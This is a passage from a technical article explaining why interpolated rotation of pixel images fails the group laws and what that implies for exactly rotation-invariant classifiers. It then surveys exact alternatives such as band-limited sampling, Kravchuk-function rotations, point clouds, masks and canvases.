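So each row of A has exactly one positive entry. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that each row of B has only one, so no two rows of A have their positive entry in the same column. Therefore A rearranges the pixels and may multiply each pixel's value by a positive number.

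*Nonnegative matrices with nonnegative inverses* (DeMarr, 1972) extends this old result to infinite matrices whose columns each have finitely many non-zero entries. A bilinear rotation of an endless grid has such a matrix, because each source pixel contributes only to output pixels near its rotated position. Removing the image's frame therefore does not make the scheme a group action.

If a scheme averages pixels with non-negative weights and obeys both group laws at every angle, the multiplying numbers must all be 1. If W(θ) multiplies a pixel by d, then W(−θ) must multiply it by 1/d. No weight in an average exceeds 1, so d and 1/d are both at most 1, which means d = 1. The scheme therefore only permutes pixels. By the theorem on finite sets, an action of all rotations by permutations of n pixels leaves every pixel where it is, so the scheme never rotates the image.

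It may still be possible to undo a blur by other means. In the three-by-three image, every original value can be recovered after a turn of 45 degrees. The original corner (1, 1) equals twice the new value at (1, 0), minus 0.707 times each of the new values at (1, 1) and (1, −1), minus 0.172 times the centre. The theorem requires the minus signs. This inverse sharpens the image, so it cannot be a bilinear rotation by the opposite angle. It would also magnify small errors in the stored values.

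Giving up the identity law does not help either. Suppose a turn by 0 degrees may blur the image, but all turns must still combine correctly. *Regular Nonnegative Matrices* (Plemmons, 1973) cites a theorem of D. R. Brown that every compact (closed and bounded) group of non-negative matrices is finite. The identity element of such a group can be a blur instead of I. If the weights change continuously with the angle, the matrices W(θ) form a compact group, so there are finitely many of them, and dividing the angle as before shows that they are all the same matrix. For example, if a program replaced every ring of pixels by its average brightness, whatever the angle, its turns would combine correctly but would all have the same effect.

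### Wrap-around borders and other ways out

Wrap-around is the most natural way to try to fix the problems at the frame. A lookup that leaves the frame on the right re-enters on the left, as if copies of the image tiled the plane. No output pixel then needs an invented value, and the weights in every row add up to exactly 1. With wrap-around, shifts by whole pixels form a group action.

Ding and Rhee (2014) prove in *When a Matrix and Its Inverse Are Nonnegative* that a matrix with non-negative entries and rows that add up to 1 has an inverse of the same kind only if it is a permutation. Bilinear rotation by 45 degrees with wrap-around is not a permutation, so rotating back by 45 degrees does not undo it.

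With wrap-around, the target corner in the three-by-three example still holds 0.293 after two turns of 45 degrees. The only change is that the opposite corner, (−1, 1), now holds 0.207, because its lookup leaves the frame on the left and re-enters next to the bright pixel.

Other common fills fail for the same reason. The documentation for *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, a resampling function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, lists zeros, repeated border values and reflection at the border. Repeating or reflecting only changes which source pixels receive the weights, which stay non-negative. A constant grey fill adds an image that does not depend on p to W(θ)p, but two opposite turns can still cancel for every p only if their matrices are inverses.

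The theorem also applies to wider averages, provided none of their weights are negative. *Resampling*, a chapter of a draft textbook on image processing, describes the cubic B-spline, a smooth kernel that spreads over four pixels in each direction and is positive throughout. The theorem therefore applies to it, as it does to bilinear interpolation. Other bicubic kernels and the Lanczos kernel have negative weights, so the theorem does not cover them.

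### Repeated rotation as a random walk

The failure of the group laws also affects classifiers when a program applies the same rotation many times. Take an image centred on the origin, with an even number of pixels on each side, bilinear interpolation and black fill, the same set-up that Fischer and colleagues use. Let W be the matrix for a 45-degree turn.

The bilinear weights are non-negative and can serve as probabilities. Suppose a marker starts on an output pixel, turns back by 45 degrees to its donor position, and then moves at random to one of the four surrounding pixel centres, with the weights as the probabilities. The output value is the average of the source values at the places where the marker may land, with 0 for any place outside the frame. For an image after k turns, the marker takes k such steps, from the last turn back to the first, and stops if it leaves the frame. Each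 value in the final image is then the average, over all possible paths, of the original pixel values where the paths end, with 0 for any path that leaves the frame.

Turning the marker does not change its distance from the centre, but the random move does. Horizontally, the marker moves back by a with probability 1 − a and forward by 1 − a with probability a. These moves average to zero, and their mean square is a(1 − a). The vertical direction works in the same way. If the marker starts at distance r from the centre, its mean squared distance after one step is therefore

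r² + a(1 − a) + b(1 − b).

The increase is zero only if the donor position is a pixel centre. On an even-sized image this never happens at 45 degrees. The pixel centres have coordinates such as ½ and 3½, so x − y and x + y are whole numbers, and the donor position has coordinates (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. A whole number divided by √2 is either zero or irrational, but the coordinates of a pixel centre are nonzero and rational. The mean squared distance therefore grows at every step, and because the frame has finitely many pixels, it grows by at least some fixed positive amount v each time.

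But a marker inside the frame is at most R from the centre, the distance of the corner pixels, and a single step takes it less than √2 farther out. The average number of steps before it leaves is therefore at most (R + √2)²/v. Since this is finite, the marker eventually leaves with probability 1. Every entry of Wᵏ therefore tends to zero as k grows, so applying W repeatedly makes any image fade to black.

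In the smallest case, a uniformly white image of two by two pixels, each output pixel takes 79.3 percent of its weight from inside the frame. Eight turns should restore the image but leave only 15.6 percent of its brightness, and 20 turns leave less than 1 percent.

Larger images fade much more slowly. If the fractions a and b are spread evenly, the squared distance grows by 1/3 per step on average. A marker starting at the centre of a 28 by 28 pixel image then needs roughly 14² × 3, or about 600, steps to leave. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size for classifiers, it needs about 38,000.

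The image blurs long before it goes dark. In *Linear Interpolation Revitalized*, Blu, Thévenaz and Unser (2004) rotated a 512 by 512 pixel photograph 15 times by 24 degrees, for a full turn. With ordinary linear interpolation, the result was visibly blurred. In the random walk model, each final value is an average over positions with a typical spread of about 1.6 pixels in each direction.

Blu and colleagues also explain why the errors do not cancel. Linear interpolation joins neighbouring samples with straight lines, which always lie above a curve that bends upwards and below one that bends downwards. Each pass therefore raises the dark valleys of an image and lowers its bright peaks.

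Some fluid simulations have the same problem. They trace each parcel of fluid back to where it came from and interpolate the flow there, much as a program looks up a donor position. *A quantitative analysis of the dissipation inherent in semi-Lagrangian advection* calculates how strongly this interpolation damps waves of different lengths and expresses the damping as an effective viscosity.

### An exactly invariant classifier is constant

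Suppose that a classifier computes scores F(p) that vary continuously with the pixel values, as those of ordinary neural networks do. Suppose also that its scores are exactly the same before and after this one operation, the 45-degree turn, for every array p. Then

F(p) = F(Wp) = F(W²p) = … = F(Wᵏp).

The arrays Wᵏp tend to the black image, so by continuity F(p) equals the scores of the black image. Since this holds for every p, the classifier gives every image the same scores.

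A classifier that returns only a label is not continuous, because its output changes abruptly from one label to another. The argument still works if all sufficiently dark images get the same label as the black image. After enough turns, any image is that dark, and exact invariance means that turning never changed its label, so the original image must also have the black image's label.

Quarter turns don't have this problem. The matrix of a quarter turn is a permutation matrix whose fourth power is I, so repeating the turn loses no image detail. Cohen and Welling's networks can therefore be exactly invariant to quarter turns and still tell images apart.

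With an odd number of pixels per side, the centre pixel lies on the origin and keeps its value. It is its own donor at every angle, so a marker that reaches it stays there. At 45 degrees it is the only such pixel, so the marker eventually either leaves the frame or ends at the centre. Repeated turns therefore lead to a fixed pattern multiplied by the original centre value. In the three-by-three image, this pattern has 1 at the centre, 0.293 at the middle of each side and 0.172 in each corner. A continuous classifier that is exactly invariant can therefore depend only on the centre pixel.

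The result also depends on the fill. With a constant grey fill, repeated turns bring an even-sized image towards uniform grey instead of black, and the classifier is still constant. If the program repeats the edge pixels, no weight leaves the frame and uniform images don't change. The turn then leaves some weighted average of the pixels exactly unchanged, so a classifier can depend on it. In a two-by-two image, repeated turns bring all four pixels towards their common average, which is all that an exactly invariant continuous classifier can use.

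### What the argument leaves open

The proof assumes arrays of real numbers. If the program rounds to whole numbers after every turn, a faint image can persist. For example, if every pixel in a two-by-two image has the value 2, a 45-degree turn lowers each value to 1.59, which rounds back to 2. A classifier of 8-bit images could therefore be exactly invariant and still distinguish this image from a black one.

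A more important assumption is that the invariance holds for every array, including images that the program has already rotated hundreds of times. In practice, people usually care about natural photographs rotated once. A classifier can give the same answer for a photograph and its rotated copy but a different answer when that copy is rotated again, in which case the chain of equations above fails after the first equation.

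The chain also fails if each turn can change a score slightly, because changes of up to ε per turn can add up to kε over k turns. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, a tolerance of 0.001 per turn adds up to 0.6 over 600 turns, which is large if scores range from 0 to 1. The proof therefore does not rule out a useful classifier that is approximately invariant.

The size of the errors depends on the grid and the image. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* gives a bound on the loss of equivariance that includes a term for the finite grid of directions on which a network samples its filters. With linear interpolation, this term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of grid points, but with nearest-neighbour interpolation a finer grid does not reduce it. In the images themselves, broad shapes change very little in a single turn because of the factor cos(π/L).

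Schlesinger and colleagues measured the effect of a single rotation on raw pixels. They used linear CKA, a similarity score for two sets of data that does not change when one of them is permuted. The departure from perfect similarity was exactly zero at quarter turns and on the order of 0.0001 at the angles between them. For the outputs of their networks, the departure peaked at values from 0.04 to 0.51, so damage to the input explains very little of the networks' errors. However, linear CKA mainly reflects the strongest variations in a set of images, which tend to be coarse, so a loss of fine texture would hardly affect it.

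## Rotations that do obey the group laws, and what they cost

Quarter turns are exact because they map the square pixel grid onto itself. A different grid allows different exact turns, but never more than six. To rotate exactly by any angle, a program has to restrict which images it handles, let every pixel affect every other, or stop using a pixel grid.

### Which turns a grid allows

A lattice is the set of points that whole-number combinations of two fixed steps, a and b, can reach from the origin. The square pixel grid is one example. Suppose that a turn by θ carries a lattice onto itself. The turned steps are then whole-number combinations of a and b, so the matrix that describes the turn in terms of a and b has whole-number entries. The sum of its diagonal entries, called the trace, is therefore a whole number. The trace of a matrix does not depend on the choice of steps, and with ordinary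 perpendicular axes the trace of a rotation is 2 cos θ. This leaves only five possibilities:

| 2 cos θ | Angle | Order (turns needed to return to the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 60° | 6 |
| 0 | 90° | 4 |
| −1 | 120° | 3 |
| −2 | 180° | 2 |

No lattice allows exact turns of both 60 and 90 degrees, because turning by 90 and back by 60 would give an exact turn of 30 degrees, and 2 cos 30° is about 1.73, not an integer. The choice is therefore between the square grid, with four exact turns, and the hexagonal grid, with six.

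In a hexagonal grid, a and b have the same length and meet at 60 degrees. A turn by 60 degrees takes a to b and b to b − a, so the pixel with coordinates (m, n) moves to (−n, m + n). Six such turns take (1, 0) through (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1) and back to (1, 0). If the frame is a regular hexagon centred on a pixel, no pixel leaves it, so the turns permute the pixels, as quarter turns do on a square. But the hexagonal grid has no exact turn of 90 degrees. Most images also come on square grids, so a program has to resample them once to use a hexagonal grid.

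### Band-limited images on an endless grid

Sampling theory lets us keep the square grid and all angles if we restrict the images. We treat a picture as a sum of waves, each with a frequency (u, v), where u and v are the numbers of cycles per pixel horizontally and vertically. A picture is band-limited if it contains no frequencies beyond some limit. By the sampling theorem, a picture's values at the pixel centres determine it everywhere if |u| and |v| are below one half for every wave in it.

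Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, base an image-generating network on this theorem. They treat the continuous picture as the real signal and the pixels as a convenient encoding of it. The formula that recovers the picture from its pixels is

f(x, y) = Σ p(m, n) sinc(x − m) sinc(y − n), where sinc(t) = sin(πt)/(πt),

and the sum runs over the whole endless grid. The sinc function is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number, so the recovered picture agrees with the stored values at the pixel centres. Between them, it uses pixels at any distance, some with negative weights. Halfway between two pixels in a row, the nearest two have weights of 0.64 each, the next two −0.21 each, and so on with alternating signs. The obstacle for non-negative weights therefore does not apply. A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation lowers the contrast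 of a wave that repeats every four pixels to 71 percent, but with sinc interpolation the wave keeps its full height.

To rotate an array p, let T be the step that recovers the continuous picture, L_θ the rotation of that picture, and S the step that reads off its values at the pixel centres. The rotation of the array is ρ(θ) = S L_θ T. Two turns in a row give

ρ(α)ρ(β) = S L_α T S L_β T.

The composition law holds if the T S in the middle changes nothing, because L_α L_β = L_(α+β). That requires all the picture's frequencies to still be below the limit after the first rotation.

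Rotating a picture rotates its frequencies by the same angle. The frequencies that a square grid can represent form a square, with u and v each between −½ and ½, and most rotations move the corners of this square outside it. Karras and colleagues point out that an image must therefore keep its frequencies within a disc, here of radius ½, to be rotated by any angle without loss. For arrays that meet this condition and have a finite sum of squares, ρ is an exact group action for all angles, so ρ(−θ) undoes ρ(θ).

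A diagonal wave with frequency (0.45, 0.45) lies outside the disc. The grid can represent it, but turning it 45 degrees clockwise changes its frequency to (0.636, 0), which the grid cannot represent. At the pixel centres, a wave with 0.636 cycles per pixel has the same values as one with 0.364, so the recovered picture contains the lower-frequency wave. Turning the picture back gives a diagonal wave with frequency (0.257, 0.257), which is much coarser than the original.

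The square has area 1 and the disc has area π/4, so rotation cannot keep 1 − π/4, or 21.5 percent, of the frequencies that the grid can represent. These corner frequencies are fine diagonal patterns, such as the single-pixel checkerboard, which lies exactly at the corner of the square.

The filter that removes the corners also alters an isolated bright pixel. Such a pixel contains all the frequencies in the square in equal strength, so filtering removes 21.5 percent of its energy (the sum of the squared values). A pixel of value 1 falls to 0.79, its four direct neighbours rise to 0.14, and its diagonal neighbours fall to −0.08, with fainter ripples farther out. This pattern is circularly symmetric, so rotating it about its centre leaves it unchanged.

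If a program applies this filter as part of every rotation, the angles still add correctly, but a rotation of 0 degrees removes the corner frequencies and so violates the identity law. The program can still rotate images because the filter has negative weights, whereas an averaging scheme that violated the identity law could not rotate them at all.

A picture whose frequencies lie within a disc needs fewer samples on a hexagonal grid than on a square one. Sampling repeats the disc at regular intervals, and the copies must not overlap. If the disc has diameter 1, each copy takes up a square of area 1 on a square grid and a hexagon of area 0.866 on a hexagonal grid. The number of samples needed is proportional to that area, which explains the 13.4 percent saving given in the chapter *Hexagonal QMF Banks and Wavelets* (1998). Only 9.3 percent of each hexagon lies outside the disc.

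### Why a finite picture cannot qualify

No picture of finite extent is strictly band-limited, unless it is blank. To see why, suppose that a picture is zero outside some frame and has no frequencies above some limit. Sample it on a grid so fine that the limit is below 0.4 cycles per sample. Only finitely many samples p(m, n) differ from zero, so the strength of the frequency (u, v) is a finite sum,

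Σ p(m, n) e^(−2πi(mu + nv)).

For any fixed v, this is a power of z = e^(−2πiu) times a polynomial in z. It must be zero for every u between 0.4 and 0.5. A polynomial with infinitely many zeros has only zero coefficients, so for each m, the sum of p(m, n) e^(−2πinv) over n is zero for every v. The same argument applied to v shows that every p(m, n) is zero.

The exact action therefore needs an infinite array. If a program surrounds a stored image with zeros and applies the sinc formula, the recovered picture is zero at the pixel centres outside the frame but generally not between them. After a 45-degree rotation, many pixels outside the frame have non-zero values, and an exact rotation must keep them all. Karras and colleagues accept an approximation and store a region slightly larger than the picture.

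A network's own layers can also introduce frequencies above the limit. Many networks set negative values to zero after each filtering step, which creates sharp creases with arbitrarily high frequencies. Karras and colleagues temporarily double the resolution before this operation and then filter the result. In the version of their network designed for rotation, this filter is circular, because a square filter would keep the frequencies in the corners.

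Another kind of limit allows a picture to be described by finitely many numbers. *Accurate Image Rotation Using Hermite Expansions* (Park, Leibon and colleagues, 2009) describes a picture as a sum of Hermite functions, which are polynomials in x and y multiplied by a round bell-shaped curve. Rotation replaces x and y with weighted sums of x and y, which does not raise the degree of a polynomial, and it leaves the bell unchanged. Rotating a sum of Hermite functions up to some degree therefore gives another sum up to the same degree, and an invertible rule gives the new coefficients. But these functions are defined on the continuous plane, so the program still has to convert pixels to coefficients and back.

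### Rotating an array through Kravchuk functions

Kurt Bernardo Wolf, a physicist at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and his co-authors removed that difficulty with a discrete version of Hermite functions. Their method gives an exact action of all rotations on N by N arrays of real numbers. The action is unitary, which here means it preserves the sum of the squared pixel values.

The building blocks are the Kravchuk functions Ψ₀, Ψ₁, …, Ψ_(N−1), each a list of N numbers. The first is a discrete bell curve made from the square roots of binomial coefficients, and each later one changes sign once more than the one before. They are orthonormal, meaning that the entry-by-entry product of two functions sums to 0 if they are different and 1 if they are the same. Any N by N image can therefore be written exactly as a weighted sum of the N² products Ψ_j(x)Ψ_k(y).

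Urzúa and Wolf (2022), in *Unitary rotation of pixellated polychromatic images*, set out the rotation in these steps:

1. Compute how much of each product Ψ_j(x)Ψ_k(y) the image contains. This gives N² coefficients.
2. Sort them by the total n = j + k. Within each total, combine the products into new orthonormal functions Λ_(n,m), using the same coefficients that turn Hermite functions from square to polar form. The whole number m gives the number of cycles in one trip round the centre.
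3. Multiply the coefficient of each Λ_(n,m) by e^(−imθ), a complex number of size 1 called a phase. In the continuous plane, this is exactly what rotation by θ does to a function with m cycles.
4. Change back to pixels.

In a single formula, the weight of source pixel q′ in output pixel q is

R(q, q′; θ) = Σ Λ_(n,m)(q) e^(−imθ) Λ_(n,m)(q′)*,

where the sum runs over n and m and the star means complex conjugation. The functions for m and −m are conjugates, so the weights are real.

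The group laws follow from this formula. At θ = 0 the phases are all 1, so reversing steps 1 and 2 returns the original image. When one turn follows another, the change back to pixels after the first cancels the change to polar form before the second, so their phases multiply, and e^(−imα)e^(−imβ) = e^(−im(α+β)). A turn by −θ multiplies by the opposite phases, which undoes a turn by θ. The inverse of the rotation matrix is its transpose.

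The three-by-three image is small enough to check by hand. Its Kravchuk functions are (0.5, 0.707, 0.5), (−0.707, 0, 0.707) and (0.5, −0.707, 0.5). If the upper right corner has the value 1 and the rest is black, a clockwise turn of 45 degrees gives

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.104 | −0.25 | 0.604 |
| Centre | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bottom | −0.104 | −0.25 | 0.604 |

A second turn of 45 degrees gives exactly 1 in the lower right corner and 0 everywhere else, as a single quarter turn does. Bilinear interpolation with black fill left only 0.293 in that corner.

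The intermediate image hardly looks like a rotated dot. After a 45-degree rotation, the dot's true position is (1.41, 0), which is outside the frame. Because the method is lossless, it cannot crop the dot and must encode it in the nine available pixels.

Larger examples behave the same way. Krötzsch, Uriostegui and Wolf (2014), in *Unitary rotations in two-, three-, and D-dimensional Cartesian data arrays*, rotated a letter R on a 17 by 17 grid from 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 6 degrees, applying the same matrix each time. In *Unitary rotation and gyration of pixelated images on rectangular screens* (Urzúa and Wolf, 2016), six rotations of 30 degrees turn a letter F on a 41 by 25 grid into an exact upside-down copy. Halfway through, at 90 degrees, the letter looks squeezed because it has to fit a frame of the wrong shape.

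Repeated turns do not fade the image, so the argument that an exactly invariant classifier must be constant does not apply. Step 3 changes the phase of each polar coefficient but not its size, so a classifier that uses only these sizes is exactly invariant to this operation at every angle. It can still tell many images apart, but it is not exactly invariant to bilinear rotation or to the change in a camera's image when the object turns.

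Any orthonormal basis with suitable phases would satisfy the group laws, so other methods are possible, including many whose results look nothing like rotation. The coefficients that Urzúa and Wolf call unique are unique only within the physical model from which they derive them. The reason to choose Kravchuk functions is that they approach Hermite functions as the grid becomes finer, so the result approaches a true rotation.

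In three dimensions, Krötzsch and colleagues rotated a cube of data through successive turns of its flat layers. Each rotation can be undone, but two in a row generally do not equal the single rotation they should combine to. Urzúa and Wolf (2022), in *Arbitrary unitary rotation of three-dimensional pixellated images*, restored the composition law by using functions suited to a sphere.

### The price of losing nothing

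Every output pixel depends on every input pixel, so the full matrix has N⁴ entries. For a 224 by 224 image, that is about 2.5 billion, whereas bilinear interpolation needs about 200,000 weights. In three dimensions the number grows to N⁶. Urzúa and Wolf report that an earlier program took about 78 hours to rotate a 61 by 37 greyscale image. With a better way of computing the functions and a faster programming language, rotating one colour layer of a 52 by 52 image took about 250 seconds, and all three took about 12 minutes.

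Krötzsch and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no fast algorithm seemed to exist, but a program can avoid building the full matrix by applying the Kravchuk functions first along the rows and then along the columns, and combining coefficients only within each total n. This takes roughly 5N³ multiplications, or about 50 million for the 224 by 224 image, once the program has computed the functions. *Quantum Kravchuk Transform using su(2) fast-forwarding* (Guan and Katiyar, 2026) cites an approximate method that reduces the work for a closely related transform of N numbers from order N² to order N. That method could speed up the changes between pixels and coefficients, but the rotations would then satisfy the group laws only approximately.

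Sharp edges in the original image produce ripples parallel to them in the rotated image, and faster computation would not remove them. Some values also fall outside the permitted range. The image of the letter F contained only zeros and ones, but after a 60-degree rotation its values ran from −0.31 to 1.38. The ripples shrink as the grid becomes finer. Smoothing the image beforehand or clipping the out-of-range values also makes the result look better, but Urzúa and Wolf note that the method is then no longer unitary.

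These rotations also distort uniform areas. On a five-by-five grid, rotating an all-white image with value 1 by 45 degrees gives 1.21 at the middle of each side and 0.84 in the corners. The simplest Kravchuk function is a bell curve rather than a constant, so nothing in the method keeps a constant image constant.

Storing the result in 8 bits breaks the group laws again. If the bright corner in the three-by-three example has the value 200, the first turn produces values such as 120.7, −20.7 and −50. Rounding and clipping turn these into 121, 0 and 0. The second turn then gives 171 instead of 200 in the target corner, 36 in the two corners next to it, and 25 at the middle of each side.

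Clipping causes most of this error. If the program kept negative whole numbers, the second turn would give 200.4 in the target corner and values between -0.4 and 0.4 elsewhere, and rounding would restore the exact answer. But that would be luck, because a limited range of whole numbers still gives only finitely many images. The laws must therefore fail for some image and angle, by the finite-set theorem.

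Urzúa and Wolf avoid clipping by rescaling the values for display so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. They apply further rotations to the unscaled array of real numbers. The group laws hold for that array, but not for the displayed image.

### Point clouds

A point cloud describes a shape as a list of coordinates, such as the positions a laser scanner measures on a surface. To rotate it, a program multiplies each point's coordinates by the rotation matrix R(θ). The points don't have to land on a grid or fit inside a frame, so the program doesn't need to interpolate, fill gaps or crop.

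Two digitized rotations of the point (4, 0) by the 3-4-5 angle did not match one rotation by double the angle, because the first rotation rounded (3.2, 2.4) to a grid point. A point cloud stores (3.2, 2.4) without rounding, so the second rotation gives (1.12, 3.84), the same as one rotation by double the angle. Both group laws hold for every point, as they do for rotations of the plane. They also hold in three dimensions, where the order of the rotations matters.

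Rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so a classifier that uses only these distances is exactly invariant at every angle. It can distinguish a cube from a sphere, and its invariance does not require a restriction on frequencies or a special basis.

A computer stores coordinates with limited precision, so the finite-set theorem still applies to them. But for coordinates of a few metres in 32-bit numbers, the error from one rotation is about a micrometre or less, and the program adds no blur or invented values. The larger errors return if the program sorts the points into a grid of small cubes, because this rounds their positions to the grid.

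## What cropping and filling do to the corners

Unlike a point cloud, a stored image has a frame, and the frame alone is enough to break the group laws. We can separate the frame's effect from the pixel grid's by imagining a picture of unlimited resolution, with a value at every point of a square and nothing outside it. Rotating this picture needs no interpolation, but a program that keeps the result in the original square still has to crop the parts that stick out and fill the areas left empty.

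### The share of a square that a turn cuts off

When a square image of side 1 is rotated about its centre by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, its corners stick out of the original frame as four equal right triangles. The hypotenuse of each triangle lies along the frame. If its length is h, the other two sides have lengths h cos θ and h sin θ.

Each side of the turned square has three parts: a piece of length h cos θ that belongs to the triangle at one end, a piece of length h sin θ that belongs to the triangle at the other end, and a middle piece inside the frame. The middle piece also has length h, because the turned square cuts off the frame's corners in the same way as the frame cuts off the square's. The three pieces add up to the whole side, so

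h(1 + sin θ + cos θ) = 1.

The four triangles have a total area of 2h² sin θ cos θ. The square of 1 + sin θ + cos θ is 2(1 + sin θ)(1 + cos θ), so the turn cuts off this share of the picture:

sin θ cos θ / ((1 + sin θ)(1 + cos θ)).

Rotating a square image about its center and keeping the original frame crops off 7.3 percent of the image at 10 degrees, 15.5 percent at 30 degrees and a maximum of 17.2 percent at 45 degrees. The image and the frame have the same area, so an equal share of the frame is left empty and must be filled.

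At 45 degrees, a digitized rotation also leaves 17.2 percent of pixels empty. With u = sin θ + cos θ, the corner loss is (u − 1)/(u + 1) and the share of empty pixels is (u − 1)². These are equal only at a quarter turn (u = 1) or at 45 degrees (u² = 2). At small angles, the corner loss is much larger. In an image of a million pixels, a turn of 1 degree cuts off about 8,600 pixels (0.86 percent) and leaves about 300 empty.

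Rotating a picture about a point other than its centre can cut off far more of it. In one example from the University of Edinburgh reference, even a half turn moves much of the picture out of the frame.

### Two turns cut off more than one

After a 45-degree turn, the part of the picture that remains is a regular octagon. A second 45-degree turn maps this octagon onto itself, so the result is correct inside the octagon but has fill in all four corners of the frame. A single 90-degree turn keeps the corners. The composition law therefore fails in the corners, which make up 17.2 percent of the frame, even with perfect interpolation. Turning by 45 degrees and then back also leaves the four corners filled, so the second turn does not undo the first.

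Splitting a rotation into more steps cuts off more of the picture. A single turn of 60 degrees loses 15.5 percent, while two turns of 30 degrees leave a regular polygon with 12 sides and lose 19.6 percent. Ninety turns of 1 degree leave a polygon with 360 sides, which is practically a disc, and lose 21.5 percent, whereas a single quarter turn loses nothing.

In *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images*, Boominathan, Srinivas and Babu (2016) rotate a photograph by 45 degrees and back, using a program that crops the result and scales it up again. They get a magnified view of the middle of the photograph instead of the original.

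### Partial group actions

Mathematicians have a concept for a rotation that applies only to points that stay inside the frame. In a partial group action, each group element g has a one-to-one map from one part of a set to another part, instead of from the whole set to itself. Batista (2016), in *Partial actions*, gives a definition that amounts to two conditions:

- The map of the identity applies to the whole set and changes nothing.
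- If the map of h applies to a point x, and the map of g applies to the result, then the map of gh applies to x and gives the same final point.

The second condition works in only one direction, because the map of gh may also apply to points where the two separate steps fail. One of Batista's examples is the set of whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with shifts as the group. Subtracting 3 is possible only for numbers that are at least 3. Starting from 2, "subtract 3, then add 3" therefore fails at the first step, although the combined shift, by 0, works everywhere.

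A quarter turn moves each corner of a square frame to another corner, but a 45-degree turn moves it outside the frame, where it is cropped, so a second 45-degree turn cannot complete the quarter turn. For points that stay inside the frame at each step, angles add correctly and a turn by −θ exactly undoes a turn by θ.

Batista notes that any group action becomes a partial action when restricted to a subset of the set it acts on. *Partial and global representations of finite groups* cites Fernando Abadie's converse, that every partial action is the restriction of a full action on a larger set, and that this larger set is essentially unique.

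*Partial and global representations of finite groups* (2020) calls the larger action the "globalization" of the partial one. For the square frame, the larger set is the disc the square sweeps out as it turns. The disc's radius is half the square's diagonal, and its area is π/2 (about 1.57) times the square's.

A program cannot leave output pixels undefined, so it fills them. Every rotation then produces a complete image, but the rotation is no longer invertible, because two photographs that differ only in a part it discards become the same image. Fischer and colleagues replace the missing inverse with the set of all originals that could have produced a given rotated image. Across that set, a corner pixel that has left the frame can have any value.

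Some measurements exclude the places where the rotation is undefined, which avoids the problem. When Karras and colleagues test how well the output of their image generator rotates, they compare only a "valid region", the pixels whose interpolation filters stay inside both original images.

### Fills, canvases and masks

The empty corners are usually filled with black, but other fills can look more natural. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which is about changes of camera view, shows that reflecting a traffic-sign photograph at its border extends the background plausibly. The reflected texture is still invented, whereas a tilted camera would have recorded new parts of the scene.

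Repeating the edge or reflecting the picture only copies values that are already in the rotated picture, so it does not recover the lost corners. Neither method restores the composition law or makes a rotation invertible.

Wrap-around fill recovers some of the lost content but puts it on the wrong side of the picture. The remaining loss equals the share of empty pixels in a digitized rotation, because copies of the turned square placed one unit apart leave the same holes as the pixel squares did. At 10 degrees, wrap-around reduces the loss from 7.3 to 2.5 percent. At 45 degrees it recovers nothing, so the loss from cropping equals the share of empty pixels.

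Wrap-around works much better for shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) guarantees a network's robustness to shifts that wrap around. The paper rules out a guarantee for ordinary shifts because they can push the object out of the frame. It adds that the two kinds of shift look identical if the object moves over a uniform background.

A uniform background helps with rotations too. Suppose a program centers the square picture on a black canvas with sides √2 times as long, and fills any empty corners with black after each rotation. The picture lies inside the largest disc that fits on the canvas, and every rotation carries that disc onto itself, so no part of the picture leaves the canvas. With perfect interpolation, both group laws hold. The canvas has twice the area of the picture, so a network must either process twice as many pixels or receive the picture at a lower resolution.

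The canvas must stay the same size throughout. Many programs instead choose the smallest canvas that holds the turned picture. For a square picture, the sides of this canvas are sin θ + cos θ times as long as the original's, so its area is 1.34 times the original at 10 degrees and twice the original at 45 degrees. If the program enlarges the canvas again for the next turn, two 45-degree turns double the side length, while a single 90-degree turn leaves it unchanged.

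Temporarily enlarging the canvas does not make rotation satisfy the group laws either. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) handles different fills by extending the image on all sides with the chosen fill, rotating it and cropping it back to its original size. The added border supplies values for the empty areas, but the crop still removes the image's corners.

Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have wide black margins, so rotating them and filling the empty corners with black loses almost nothing of interest. Schlesinger and colleagues used these digits to measure the effect of rotation on raw pixels. The tiny values they found are therefore little evidence of how much photographs lose at the corners.

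Another way to avoid fill is to crop the rotated image to the largest upright square without empty areas. That square keeps 1/(sin θ + cos θ)² of the area, which is only half at 45 degrees. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses a version of this. It enlarges an image by a factor of eight, rotates it by 5 degrees, removes a 20-pixel border and shrinks the result to the original size. Scaling the cropped square up to the original frame magnifies the image, and the magnification compounds with each rotation. After two rotations of 45 degrees, the centre appears twice as large as it should.

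A circular mask, applied before any rotation, removes the corners and keeps only the largest disc that fits inside the square. Every rotation maps this disc onto itself, so the partial action becomes a full one. The disc covers π/4, or 78.5 percent, of a square image, but only 59 percent of a photograph with sides in the ratio 4 to 3.

Boominathan and colleagues use this method to train a network to recognise whether a photograph is upright, and accept the loss of the corners. Li and colleagues blacken everything outside the disc after each rotation, and point out that the choice of fill then no longer matters. With bilinear interpolation, this is true only if the disc's radius is half a pixel less than half the side, because lookups at the very edge blend in a position outside the frame. Masking during every rotation also breaks the identity law for unmasked pictures, since even a rotation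 of 0 degrees blackens their corners.

*Land cover mapping at very high resolution with rotation equivariant CNNs* (2018) applies the same idea to a network's filters. It rotates the filters and uses only the weights within a circle, because rotation could move the corner weights outside the filter's square.

With perfect interpolation, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Picture left after a 45° turn | Laws that hold |
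|---|---|---|
| Black, edge or reflected fill | 82.8% | Identity |
| Wrap-around fill | 82.8% | Identity |
| Crop to a clean square and enlarge | 50% | Identity |
| New canvas fitted at every turn | 100% | Identity |
| One fixed canvas with black fill | 100% | Identity and composition |
| Circular mask applied beforehand | 78.5% | Identity and composition |

Resampling on a pixel grid damages the image even with a fixed canvas or a mask. *Conditional Clifford-Steerable CNNs for PDE Modeling* (2025) therefore says that its circular mask makes an averaging step equivariant "in the continuum".

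### Do lost corners explain classifiers' mistakes?

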